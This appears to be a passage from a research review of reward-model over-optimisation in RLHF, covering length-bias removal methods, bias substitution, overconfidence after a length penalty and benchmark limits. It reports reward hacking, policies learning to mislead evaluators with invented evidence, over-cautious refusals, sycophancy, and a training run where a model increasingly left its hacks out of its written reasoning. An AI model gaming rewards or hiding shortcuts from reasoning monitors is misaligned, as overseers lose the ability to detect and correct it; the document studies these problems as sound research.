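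The settings may also have been wrong for the task. The researchers used the bottleneck size and penalty weight (0.1) that Miao and colleagues recommend, but chose a weight of 0.001 for the similar penalty in their own reward model. They don't report trying smaller weights for InfoRM on mathematics. InfoRM did better than the ordinary model on open-ended dialogue, where the same settings were more likely to suit the task. The new method's policy won 45.5% of comparisons against the InfoRM policy and lost 16.9%, compared with 54.8% won and 12.1% lost against the ordinary policy.

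The new method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's hidden state into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A second network tries to predict preferences from the other part, and training changes that part until the prediction fails. This is meant to collect irrelevant features such as length in the part that does not affect the reward. But length often predicts preferences, so the second network could use it, and training would then remove length from that part. Another loss term requires the two parts together to preserve the original hidden state, so length would probably move into the part that produces the reward.

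On mathematics problems, CausalRM nevertheless depended less on length than the named-feature methods did. Yang, Yang and colleagues grouped solutions by length and measured how much the average normalised reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the method that equalises reward distributions across lengths. Despite the objection above, the adversarial training helped. Without it, the standard deviation rose to 0.13, and with only an information bottleneck it was 0.14. After PPO, CausalRM's policy solved 74.0% of the in-distribution problems. GoalRM, a reward model that learns to represent progress towards a goal, reached 72.5% without targeting spurious features.

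The InfoRM and ordinary reward models in this experiment had similar accuracy on the in-distribution preference pairs (66.1% and 67.9%), but their policies differed by almost 20 points. Ranking defences by accuracy on fixed pairs, as Duan and colleagues do for ensembles, is therefore a poor guide to how they perform during optimisation.

### BNRM and its baselines

Duan and colleagues trained their reward models on 40,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma 2B. On HHH-Alignment, the ensemble was 72.2% accurate, GRM 78.7%, BNRM 83.6% and InfoRM 83.9%. BNRM did best of the four on MT-Bench and RewardBench, but the researchers trained it at five times the baselines' learning rate. BNRM also reached a given accuracy on validation data much sooner than the other methods. This could be due to the method itself or to the higher learning rate, and training the baselines at the same rate would separate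 the two explanations.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and reported an average gain of 12.15 points for BNRM over the starting policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two averages cover different tests, because the starting policy's includes ProcessBench, a hard test on which it scored 25.4%, and BNRM's does not. The table gives averages recomputed over the eight tests common to both. PoE is an earlier method that separates length from quality.

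| Reward used in PPO | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.5% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 65.9% | 62.6% |
| PoE | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| ALBM | 68.6% | 63.6% |
| InfoRM | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| BNRM | 75.0% | 62.3% |

The gain is 7.5 points for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. TriviaQA and the reading-comprehension test RACE account for 7.0 of those 7.5 points. For the second policy, BNRM scored lower than the ordinary reward model, the fixed penalty and both methods that target length.

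Duan and colleagues probably took their baseline scores from an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues. Nearly all the scores match to two decimal places, and the two papers share an author. Li and colleagues used a batch size of 128 in PPO, while Duan and colleagues list 16. With the same 20,000 prompts, the smaller batch size gives a policy about eight times as many updates. If Duan and colleagues did reuse the earlier scores, their comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of more training steps.

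The evidence that BNRM relies less on style is also mixed. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, the correlation between reward and length was 0.488 for an ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM. But BNRM raised accuracy on that split by only 2.7 points, compared with 6.5 on the Easy split, where style favours the correct answer. The gap between the two splits widened from about 43 to 47 points, although relying less on style should have narrowed it.

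### How the evaluator affects the ranking

A gold-model experiment can put feature removal at a disadvantage if the gold model itself rewards the spurious feature. Suppose a concise answer has a true quality of 2.0 and a padded one 1.8, and the gold model adds 0.5 for padding, so it scores them at 2.0 and 2.3. An ensemble that has learned the gold model's preferences accurately will select the padded answer, while a reward model without the length bias will select the concise one. The experiment will score the ensemble's answer 0.3 higher, although its true quality is 0.2 lower.

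All three gold-model experiments in the first table have this limitation. Their gold models learned from preference data, which may include a preference for length, and the proxies learned from the gold models' labels. If a proxy shares a bias with its gold model, removing that bias from the proxy can only make the two agree less. The experiments are better suited to comparing ensembles with InfoRM or GRM, particularly on random label noise, than to testing the removal of a named feature. None of them included a reward model with only the length bias removed.

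Language models used as judges can have similar biases, so the length of the answers matters. Li and colleagues compared policies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with a large Qwen model as judge. The policy trained with their debiasing method, DIR, had a win rate of 54.3% against the starting policy, and its answers averaged 679 tokens instead of 754. Answers from the ALBM policy averaged 722. A judge that favoured longer answers would have put DIR at a disadvantage, so its win rate is stronger evidence than it would have been if its answers had been longer. The judge and the reward model might still share other preferences, such as one for formatting.

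Duan and colleagues also had two experts with doctorates compare 50 pairs of Arena-Hard answers without knowing which policy had written them. One preferred the BNRM policy's answer in 52% of pairs and the starting policy's in 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other preferred the BNRM policy's in 50% and the starting policy's in 20%. The experts compared the trained policy only with its starting point, so their judgements suggest that the training helped but don't show whether an ensemble, or an ordinary reward model with a well-chosen KL penalty, would have helped as much.

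A fair comparison depends on how researchers tune that penalty. With a single reward model, a low coefficient allows over-optimisation and a high one limits improvement. Researchers would need to report the conservative objective's best result over a range of coefficients, and give the other methods the same number of tuning attempts.

### Combining the defences

Since the defences address different errors, combining several might work better than using one. In the clearest example, from Coste and colleagues, a conservative ensemble needed a KL penalty only a twentieth as strong as a single model did, which left the policy freer to improve.

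*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* adds a conservative objective to InfoRM. The method, called IBL, penalises answers whose representation in InfoRM's bottleneck lies far from those of the starting policy's answers. It measures this by the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the new answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier answers' representations. Because of the covariance, a difference from the mean adds more to the distance in directions where the earlier representations vary less. Suppose a representation has two independent dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new answer differs from the mean by 0.5 in each. The first dimension adds 0.25 to D² and the second adds 25.

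A KL penalty applies to any change in the policy's word probabilities, including a harmless change of phrasing. IBL penalises only changes that appear in the bottleneck, so it can leave the policy more freedom. Because the reward is computed from the same representation, the penalty covers the features that can affect the reward. GPT-4 judged that InfoRM alone produced a better policy than an ordinary reward model, and that adding IBL improved it further.

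This supports combining InfoRM with the IBL penalty, but it does not show whether their benefits add up. Testing that would require results for the penalty without InfoRM, but the penalty is measured in a bottleneck that an ordinary reward model lacks. Like other conservative objectives, IBL also does little against padding that the starting policy already produces.

Developers can use the same distance to choose the penalty's strength without a gold model. If the representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and the researchers flag any answer whose D² falls in the top 1% of that distribution. About 1% of the starting policy's own answers should be flagged by chance. A much larger share during training suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward, and the developer can strengthen the penalty or stop training.

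Li and colleagues combined feature removal with DPO by adding DIR's penalty on length information to the DPO loss, which already contains a KL coefficient. They compared the result with ordinary DPO and with a version that controls length directly. The table gives win rates against the starting policy on Arena-Hard and average response lengths in tokens.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B |
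|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.1% (701) | 38.6% (437) |
| DPO with length control | 46.6% (691) | 41.0% (407) |
| DPO with DIR | 49.1% (685) | 45.3% (405) |

DIR improved both the win rate and the length, although no version reached a 50% win rate against the policy it started from. DIR also raised Llama 3.1's average on the nine accuracy benchmarks from 64.9% to 66.0%. The paper reports a larger gain for the other policy, from 53.3% to 60.1%, but the nine scores it lists for DIR average 56.3%, so the gain was about 3 points rather than 7.

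Combining two methods of the same kind may add little. Duan and colleagues applied BNRM both to an ordinary reward model and to GRM. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, BNRM with GRM was 82.4% accurate on HHH-Alignment and 71.8% on RewardBench, slightly below the 83.6% and 72.5% for BNRM alone. With the newer Gemma 2, the combination did better on RewardBench, at 80.5% against 79.7%.

None of these experiments included an ensemble of reward models trained to ignore length, although the combination could help if that training removes the length bias imperfectly. Suppose member i keeps a length bias of c + d_i, where c is common to all members and the d_i vary around zero. An ensemble could reduce the effect of the d_i but not of c, so its benefit would depend on how much the remaining bias differs between members. Researchers could measure this by training several debiased models and comparing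 their remaining preferences for length.

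## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Most of the comparisons so far scored policies only on quality and length, so they could have missed changes in other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty and also measured how often its answers were right, how much confidence it stated in them, and how easily a user could persuade it to change them. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also gave more wrong answers to factual questions, and its stated confidence rose slightly.

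### Shorter answers and more errors

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork Llama 8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues studied. Training used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

training reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, with different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps and used groups of four answers, a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

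They then gave each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and asked for a short answer and the probability that it was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the answers. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The researchers also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. To measure sycophancy, they counted how often a policy replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after the user challenged it.

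The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
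| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and calibration unchanged, so the damage came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning in general. The AUROC also fell, which would not have happened if the policy had only raised all its stated probabilities while keeping their order.

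The length penalty increased overconfidence mostly by lowering accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for the other 0.04.

The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. The interval spans 23 percentage points at λ = 8, compared with five at λ = 0. Every policy answered the same number of questions, so the four runs at λ = 8 probably differed a great deal, and one or two of them may account for most of the fall. Four seeds are also too few for a bootstrap, the resampling method behind these intervals, to estimate the variation between runs reliably.

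### What counts as bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of removing a spurious feature by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the edited reward. They check whether the true reward changed, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
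|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The outcome can depend on the audit distribution, because the same method may estimate a different correction from different responses. It can also depend on the reference policy, so results from one policy may not carry over to another.

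In the GRPO experiment, the researchers treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the other spurious feature. They use MMLU to check for a general loss of ability. By these measures, λ = 8 produced harmful bias substitution. They consider λ = 4 an intermediate case, where the changes were too small to establish with four seeds.

This classification depends on the small rise in confidence. If confidence had stayed at 0.80, the same 15-point loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection. The definition also doesn't require the second feature to have caused the loss, or even to have moved in a harmful direction. A policy that became less sycophantic while losing accuracy would also count as harmful bias substitution.

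Whether confidence is a spurious feature is debatable. An AUROC of 0.72 means that confident answers were more often correct, so confidence carried some information about the true reward. But that figure compares answers to different questions, while a spurious feature is formally defined with the question held fixed. Confidence may therefore reflect which questions are easy without showing which of two answers to the same question is better.

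### How hedging could link length and confidence

The proposed explanation is that the penalty removed hedges. Language models can write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and elaborate more. A length penalty lowers the reward for these additions. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which would reduce the reward by 0.7 points at λ = 8.

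Reward models already discourage hedging. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models they tested scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that reward models scored the same response higher when it ended with a higher numerical confidence. Human annotators also prefer assertive text and are less likely to notice factual errors in it. A policy that can no longer gain reward from length could therefore still gain it by sounding certain.

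A simplified case from the paper's proofs shows how much of this explanation is necessary. Suppose the features of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights w. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then shifts the average features by

Σw / β

Lowering the weight on length by g changes average confidence by

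−g × Cov(length, confidence) / β

If the reference policy's longer answers are less confident, the covariance is negative and the penalty raises confidence. With a correlation of −0.3, shortening answers by one standard deviation raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. The reward model's weight on confidence does not appear in this formula, so this increase would be the same even if that weight were zero.

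The experiment therefore cannot show that optimisation moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether confidence became more important to the reward on the policy's own answers. They suggest regressing reward on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held constant. Another test would repeat the training after removing the uncertainty probe from the reward model, as Fein and colleagues did. If the reward model's preference for confident wording caused the shift, the shift should then be smaller.

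Another problem is that the explanation is about hedging, which is a matter of wording, while the experiment measured a number that the policy gave on request. Lamparth and colleagues make this distinction when discussing earlier evidence that reinforcement learning makes answers more assertive. Counting hedges in the policies' ordinary answers would test the explanation more directly.

Removing hedges also does not explain why more answers were wrong. The policy may have reasoned less before answering, which would hurt TriviaQA more than MMLU, where it only had to produce a letter. It may also have refused more often. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the marking compared answers with the correct ones. But that comparison would still count a refusal as an error.

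The accuracy figure may include a few replies that gave no readable probability. On the same set of answers, the calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8 the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, so the figures probably cover slightly different sets. This could happen if the researchers counted replies without a readable probability as wrong, but the mismatch is probably too small for such replies to account for most of the lost accuracy.

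### How much length bias there was to remove

Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, or 6%. But in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, training on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the fine-tuned starting models. The Llama policy exploited length much less, so there was less for a penalty to remove. The 256-token limit may have contributed, since answers already averaged about 200 tokens and had little room to grow.

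The smaller penalty undid the growth, bringing answers to 188 tokens, slightly below their original length, with no clear loss of accuracy. Clear damage appeared at λ = 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. This pattern fits a penalty that was too strong.

The penalty was also a fixed number, not an estimate of how much the reward rises with length. In the best-of-64 experiment, this reward model's within-prompt correlation with length was only 0.134. If its scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation of 5 points and the answers' lengths had a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the reward would rise by about 1.3 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting 4 points per 100 tokens would change that slope to −2.7, and subtracting 8 would change it to −6.7. Either penalty would therefore replace a mild preference for longer answers with a stronger preference for shorter ones.

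Under the paper's definition, removing a feature must bring the reward's dependence on it closer to zero. A penalty of 8 does this only if the original slope is above 4 points per 100 tokens. The real standard deviations could be different, so the researchers would need to estimate the slope on the policy's answers to know whether either penalty meets the definition.

A strong length penalty can reduce accuracy even without a reward model. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) studies reasoning models whose answers a program can check. In the standard approach it examines, a correct answer earns 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. This penalty often lowers performance. One of the two causes the paper identifies is a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty. The policy cannot raise this reward by using more confident wording, because the reward depends only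 on correctness and length.

Length penalties can help when training does inflate answer length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. Without a penalty, the final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. With their penalty, both grew at a moderate rate and the final answers stayed shorter. Repeating the overconfidence experiment on a policy whose answers grow this much would better test what happens when developers remove a real length bias.

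TriviaQA accuracy was also a poor measure of any benefit, because concise and padded correct answers score the same and training without a penalty had not reduced accuracy. Even a perfectly chosen penalty would probably have left the score unchanged, so the test was much more likely to reveal harm than benefit. Trying smaller values of λ and asking people to compare the resulting answers would show whether some penalty improves them. All the results come from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

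### Evidence that spurious features are coupled

Bias substitution is more likely if spurious features are correlated, but the effect depends on the direction of the correlation. Penalising length should increase sycophancy if shorter answers are more sycophantic, and reduce it if longer answers are.

Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment from *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi and colleagues, 2026) in which responses that exploited a reward model's length bias and responses that exploited its sycophancy had nearly identical representations inside the model. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also recognised the other, and training a policy to exploit only one bias also increased its exploitation of the other. This is good evidence that the two are coupled. But since they rose together, it suggests that reducing one could reduce the other, which would make a length penalty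 more useful.

Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite association in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit posts. Other users had judged the author of each post to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the post, the researchers found that answers endorsing the author's behaviour were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than the others, with a 95% interval of 108.9 to 140.0 characters.

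A second measure of sycophancy showed no reliable association with answer length. For this measure, the researchers separately asked each model for a simple verdict on whether the author was at fault. When a model excused the author, its written answer was 15.0 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of answers. The first is more relevant because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured. Both are observational, so neither can show that shortening an answer makes it more sycophantic.

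In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly. The policy already abandoned most of its correct answers when challenged, which left limited room for an increase. Giving way to a challenge also differs from endorsing someone's conduct.

In a closer parallel, Miao and colleagues trained three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and the kind of fixed length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had tested (*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, 2025). According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policies' win rates still fell late in training, with GPT-4 as the judge. Miao and colleagues attributed the remaining reward hacking to over-cautious refusals.

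This shows that controlling length does not prevent over-optimisation, since a policy may exploit other errors in the reward. It is weaker evidence of substitution, because Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty. The same refusals might have appeared without it. Excessive caution is also almost the opposite of overconfidence. If either counts as support for substitution, the theory predicts only that some other behaviour may change, not which one.

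An independent audit found other errors in the GRPO experiment's reward model that a policy could exploit. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy rewrote responses to add attributes while keeping their length the same. The reward model favoured 10 of the 17 attributes even though a language-model judge disfavoured them. These 10 included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details. The audit did not test expressed confidence, and the researchers caution that a policy will not necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

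### Training on a model's written reasoning

Training can also hide the behaviour that developers want to remove. Google estimated how training affects a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It still mentioned almost two thirds of them by the end, so its reasoning remained useful for detecting shortcuts but had become less reliable.

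Google also examined a comparable run after removing access to the written reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The quoted results do not give the change in hacking for this second run, so the comparison does not establish that the pressure also caused the 26% increase.

In both the Google run and the GRPO experiment, training reduced one visible feature of the text without producing the behaviour that developers wanted. The length penalty in the GRPO experiment acted on the feature it was meant to reduce, and the answers became shorter. In the Google run, the pressure fell on the written reasoning, so the model could take the same shortcuts and leave them out of the reasoning. Doing so hides an existing problem, whereas bias substitution requires a shift to another spurious feature.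 The Google run therefore supports caution about training on written reasoning, but it adds little evidence that removing a length bias makes models overconfident.

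## What benchmark scores and win rates show about the reward

The length penalty in the GRPO experiment shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but it hurt performance on TriviaQA. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Most papers on feature removal report only a few measures, and each of these can improve without the reward getting better.

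| Measure | What a gain supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | The reward model agrees with more labels on a fixed set of pairs | Labels or test answers that share its biases |
| Style-controlled accuracy | It relies less on length and formatting | A reversed bias, or tuning on the benchmark |
| Judge win rate | A language model prefers the new policy's answers | Longer, better formatted or more confident answers |
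| Length-controlled win rate | Length alone does not explain the judge's preference | An imperfect adjustment, or any other feature the judge likes |
| Gold reward | The policy does better by the gold model's standard | A bias that the proxy and the gold model share |
| Human rating | People prefer the answers | Errors that raters miss, or the raters' own preference for length |

### Accuracy on fixed pairs

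A reward model can rank answers accurately for the wrong reason, such as a preference for longer ones. In tests by Fein and colleagues, DeBERTa did well only when the correct answers were padded, so it would have scored well on a benchmark whose correct answers were mostly long.

Reward models that lose similar amounts of accuracy can also produce policies with quite different win rates. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data by length, which lowered the Stack reward model's accuracy by 8.1 points and the RLCD model's by 6.9. In simulated comparisons with ordinary PPO, the Stack policy won 57% of the time and the RLCD policy 44%. Balancing had reduced the Stack model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09, but the RLCD model's only from 0.67 to 0.62.

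Style-controlled benchmarks such as RM-Bench separate some of these effects by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. The best reward model in the original RM-Bench paper averaged 70.1%, but its score depended strongly on style, falling from 89.0% when style favoured the correct answer to 46.6% when it favoured the incorrect one.

The three splits also allow a rough estimate of what an edit changed. Suppose the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers is normally distributed, and a more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues reported for patterning then imply that the style bonus fell by about two thirds, while the average gap due to content fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.50 standard deviations. A gain on the Hard split alone could not show this, because better judgement of content would also produce one. The estimate applies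 only to RM-Bench's own prompts, which were also used to choose the training weights.

### Judges, gold models and people

A win rate is measured on the policy's own answers, so it can reveal damage that doesn't show up on fixed pairs. It also depends on the judge's preferences. Lamparth and colleagues review evidence that language-model judges favour longer answers, and that these judges' preference for length differs from people's.

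A judge is least informative when it applies the same standard as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on checklists that a language model marked. When the marker was weak, the share of newly credited items that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On a seven-point scale, judges without the checklist rated one trained policy 1.07 points higher than its starting point for completeness, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. A win rate based on the checklist would have shown an improvement and missed these declines.

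Length-controlled win rates correct for length imperfectly. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2025), a model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed. That range is wider than any difference from 50% in the best-of-64 tests of calibration and probe removal. Length-controlled win rates also don't correct for any preference the judge has for confident wording or formatting.

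A gold model gives exact scores at every stage of optimisation, which no other measure in the table can do inexpensively. But a rising gold score shows only that the policy is improving by the gold model's standard. Researchers could make the test more informative by building a gold reward that ignores length, adding a known preference for length to the training labels, and checking whether feature removal recovers the gold reward.

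Human ratings are closer to what developers want, but people can reward the wrong things too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) found that training increased approval from time-limited evaluators but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The policies had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. A shared rubric does not always make experts agree. When three psychiatrists used one to rate the same mental health advice in a 2026 study, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks, not because they were careless. Averaging more ratings would reduce random error but would not settle which framework the reward should follow.

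### Identical scores and four different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish successful removal of a spurious feature from bias substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark includes the exact true reward of every answer.

Their proof uses an example with three features, which could stand for length (f1), flattery (f2) and accuracy (f3). The rewards are:

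true reward = f3

proxy reward = f1 + f2 + f3

edited reward = f2 + f3

On the audit answers, the three features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A regression correctly finds that the proxy gives length a weight of 1, and the edit removes that weight. The reward then ranks 75.0% of audit pairs correctly, up from 69.6%. A developer would see a more accurate reward model with no remaining length bias.

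The developer then optimises a policy with a KL penalty. The features also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference policy's answers, but there they may be correlated. As in the earlier calculation for length and confidence, removing a weight of 1 on length changes the averages by

change in f2 = −Cov(f1, f2) / β

change in true reward = −Cov(f1, f3) / β

The covariances are taken under the reference policy. The table shows four reference policies, all with β = 1. Flattery and accuracy are uncorrelated under each.

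| Cov(f1, f2) | Cov(f1, f3) | Change in flattery | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 | Success |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | Success with a side effect |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 | Bias substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers and all three rewards are the same in every row, so the audit scores are too. The outcomes differ because the reference policies differ in how length relates to accuracy. Removing the length bonus helps if a policy's longer answers tend to be less accurate, because rewarding length then lowers accuracy, but it hurts if they tend to be more accurate, because the bonus then raises accuracy indirectly. Length never affects the true reward directly in this example, so removing a truly spurious feature can make a policy worse even when the removal is estimated correctly.

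The row label "bias substitution" is misleading if taken literally. Flattery falls by half a standard deviation, so the policy exploits both spurious features less than before. The true reward falls because longer answers had also been more accurate. The label covers both rises and falls, so researchers who report substitution also need to say which occurred.

The labels also depend on holding β fixed. In the substitution row, the policy trained on the original proxy moves 2.25 nats from the reference policy, and the one trained on the edited reward moves only 1 nat. Lowering β to 2/3 for the edited reward would make the distances equal. Average accuracy would then be 1.5 with the edited reward and 1.25 with the original, and flattery would be 1.5 with both, so the edit would count as a success. In the overcorrection row, matching the distances at 2 nats would leave accuracy slightly lower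 than with the original reward (1.41 against 1.50) and raise flattery from 1.00 to 1.41, which would count as harmful substitution. The outcomes still vary while the audit scores stay the same, so the theorem's main conclusion holds. But comparing policies at a single value of β can mislabel an edit that would help at equal divergence.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy, correlations with length and any combination of these, as long as researchers compute them on fixed answers. It therefore still applies when researchers add a sycophancy test to a length test. It does not cover win rates for an optimised policy, because those use new answers, but win rates do not show whether other spurious features have shifted.

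The proof varies the reference policy and keeps the benchmark fixed. It shows that no benchmark score can guarantee that an edit is an improvement for every policy, although developers often use leaderboards as if one could. It does not show that the four outcomes are equally common, or that benchmark scores carry no information about policies.

The proof also holds only if the audit answers are not sampled from the reference policy. If they are, and their true rewards are known, researchers can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate how the optimised policy would behave. This works only for mild optimisation, because under stronger optimisation a few rare answers receive nearly all the weight. In the three-feature example, reweighting reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 110 at a divergence of 2.25 nats, and to less than one at 5 nats.

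The choice of audit answers can change whether removing a length slope raises or lowers the true reward, even when the reference policy stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that included the square of length, so its slope depended on answer length. On one audit set, the estimated slope was 1.00, and removing it lowered the true reward by 0.10. On another set, with shorter answers, the estimated slope was −1.40, so removing it meant adding a bonus for length. This raised the true reward by 0.14 because the reference policy's longer answers were better.

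A matching theorem states that researchers can classify the outcome correctly if they optimise one policy against the original reward and one against the edited reward, and know each policy's average true reward and average spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those averages define the categories. The result is useful mainly as a guide to what to measure. It assumes that researchers can measure the true reward and have listed every spurious feature that matters, and meeting those assumptions is most of the difficulty. For example, a test of length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out shifts only in the averages of those three features.

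Sampling error complicates the classification, because no measured change is exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a change as zero if it lies within its margin of error. If a method shifted none of ten independent features, and each had a 5% error rate, at least one would still appear to shift about 40% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms to miss fewer real shifts. In a small experiment, however, a real shift could still fall within the margin of error and be treated as zero.

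### How well benchmarks predict policies

In practice, more accurate reward models tend to train better policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues used best-of-n and PPO to optimise an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. For each resulting policy, they treated each of the other reward models in turn as the gold model and measured how far the policy fell short.

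According to Lamparth and colleagues, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n, 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, and 0.67 for PPO with a moderate penalty. If the relationship is roughly normal, the more accurate of two reward models would produce the better policy about 78% of the time under best-of-n and 72% under PPO without a penalty. Testing more responses to each prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

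These figures probably overstate how useful a benchmark would be for evaluating feature removal. The reward models differed mainly in the amount of random noise in their training labels, and such noise makes a reward model worse on almost all answers. Removing a length bias may help on some answers and hurt on others, which would make accuracy a less reliable measure. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

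*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested a more favourable case, in which the reward models selected from the same answers used in the benchmark. Fourteen reward models, one of which simply scored length, each chose the best of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. Across five benchmarks, ranking the reward models by pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well they selected, with a median Kendall correlation of 0.86. Ignoring ties, this means about 93% of pairs of reward models were in the same order. A correlation coefficient, the more usual measure of agreement, reached only 0.64.

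Selecting answers with a reward model nevertheless often worked poorly. In 30 of the 70 combinations of reward model and benchmark, it did worse than always taking the same numbered sample, such as the seventeenth answer to every question. The number used for this comparison was whichever of the 32 scored best in hindsight. With about 500 questions, luck alone would put that number's score about four points above that of random choice. The reward models in these 30 cases therefore did little or no better than choosing at random. Accuracy can be a good way to rank reward models without showing that any of them is good enough to use.

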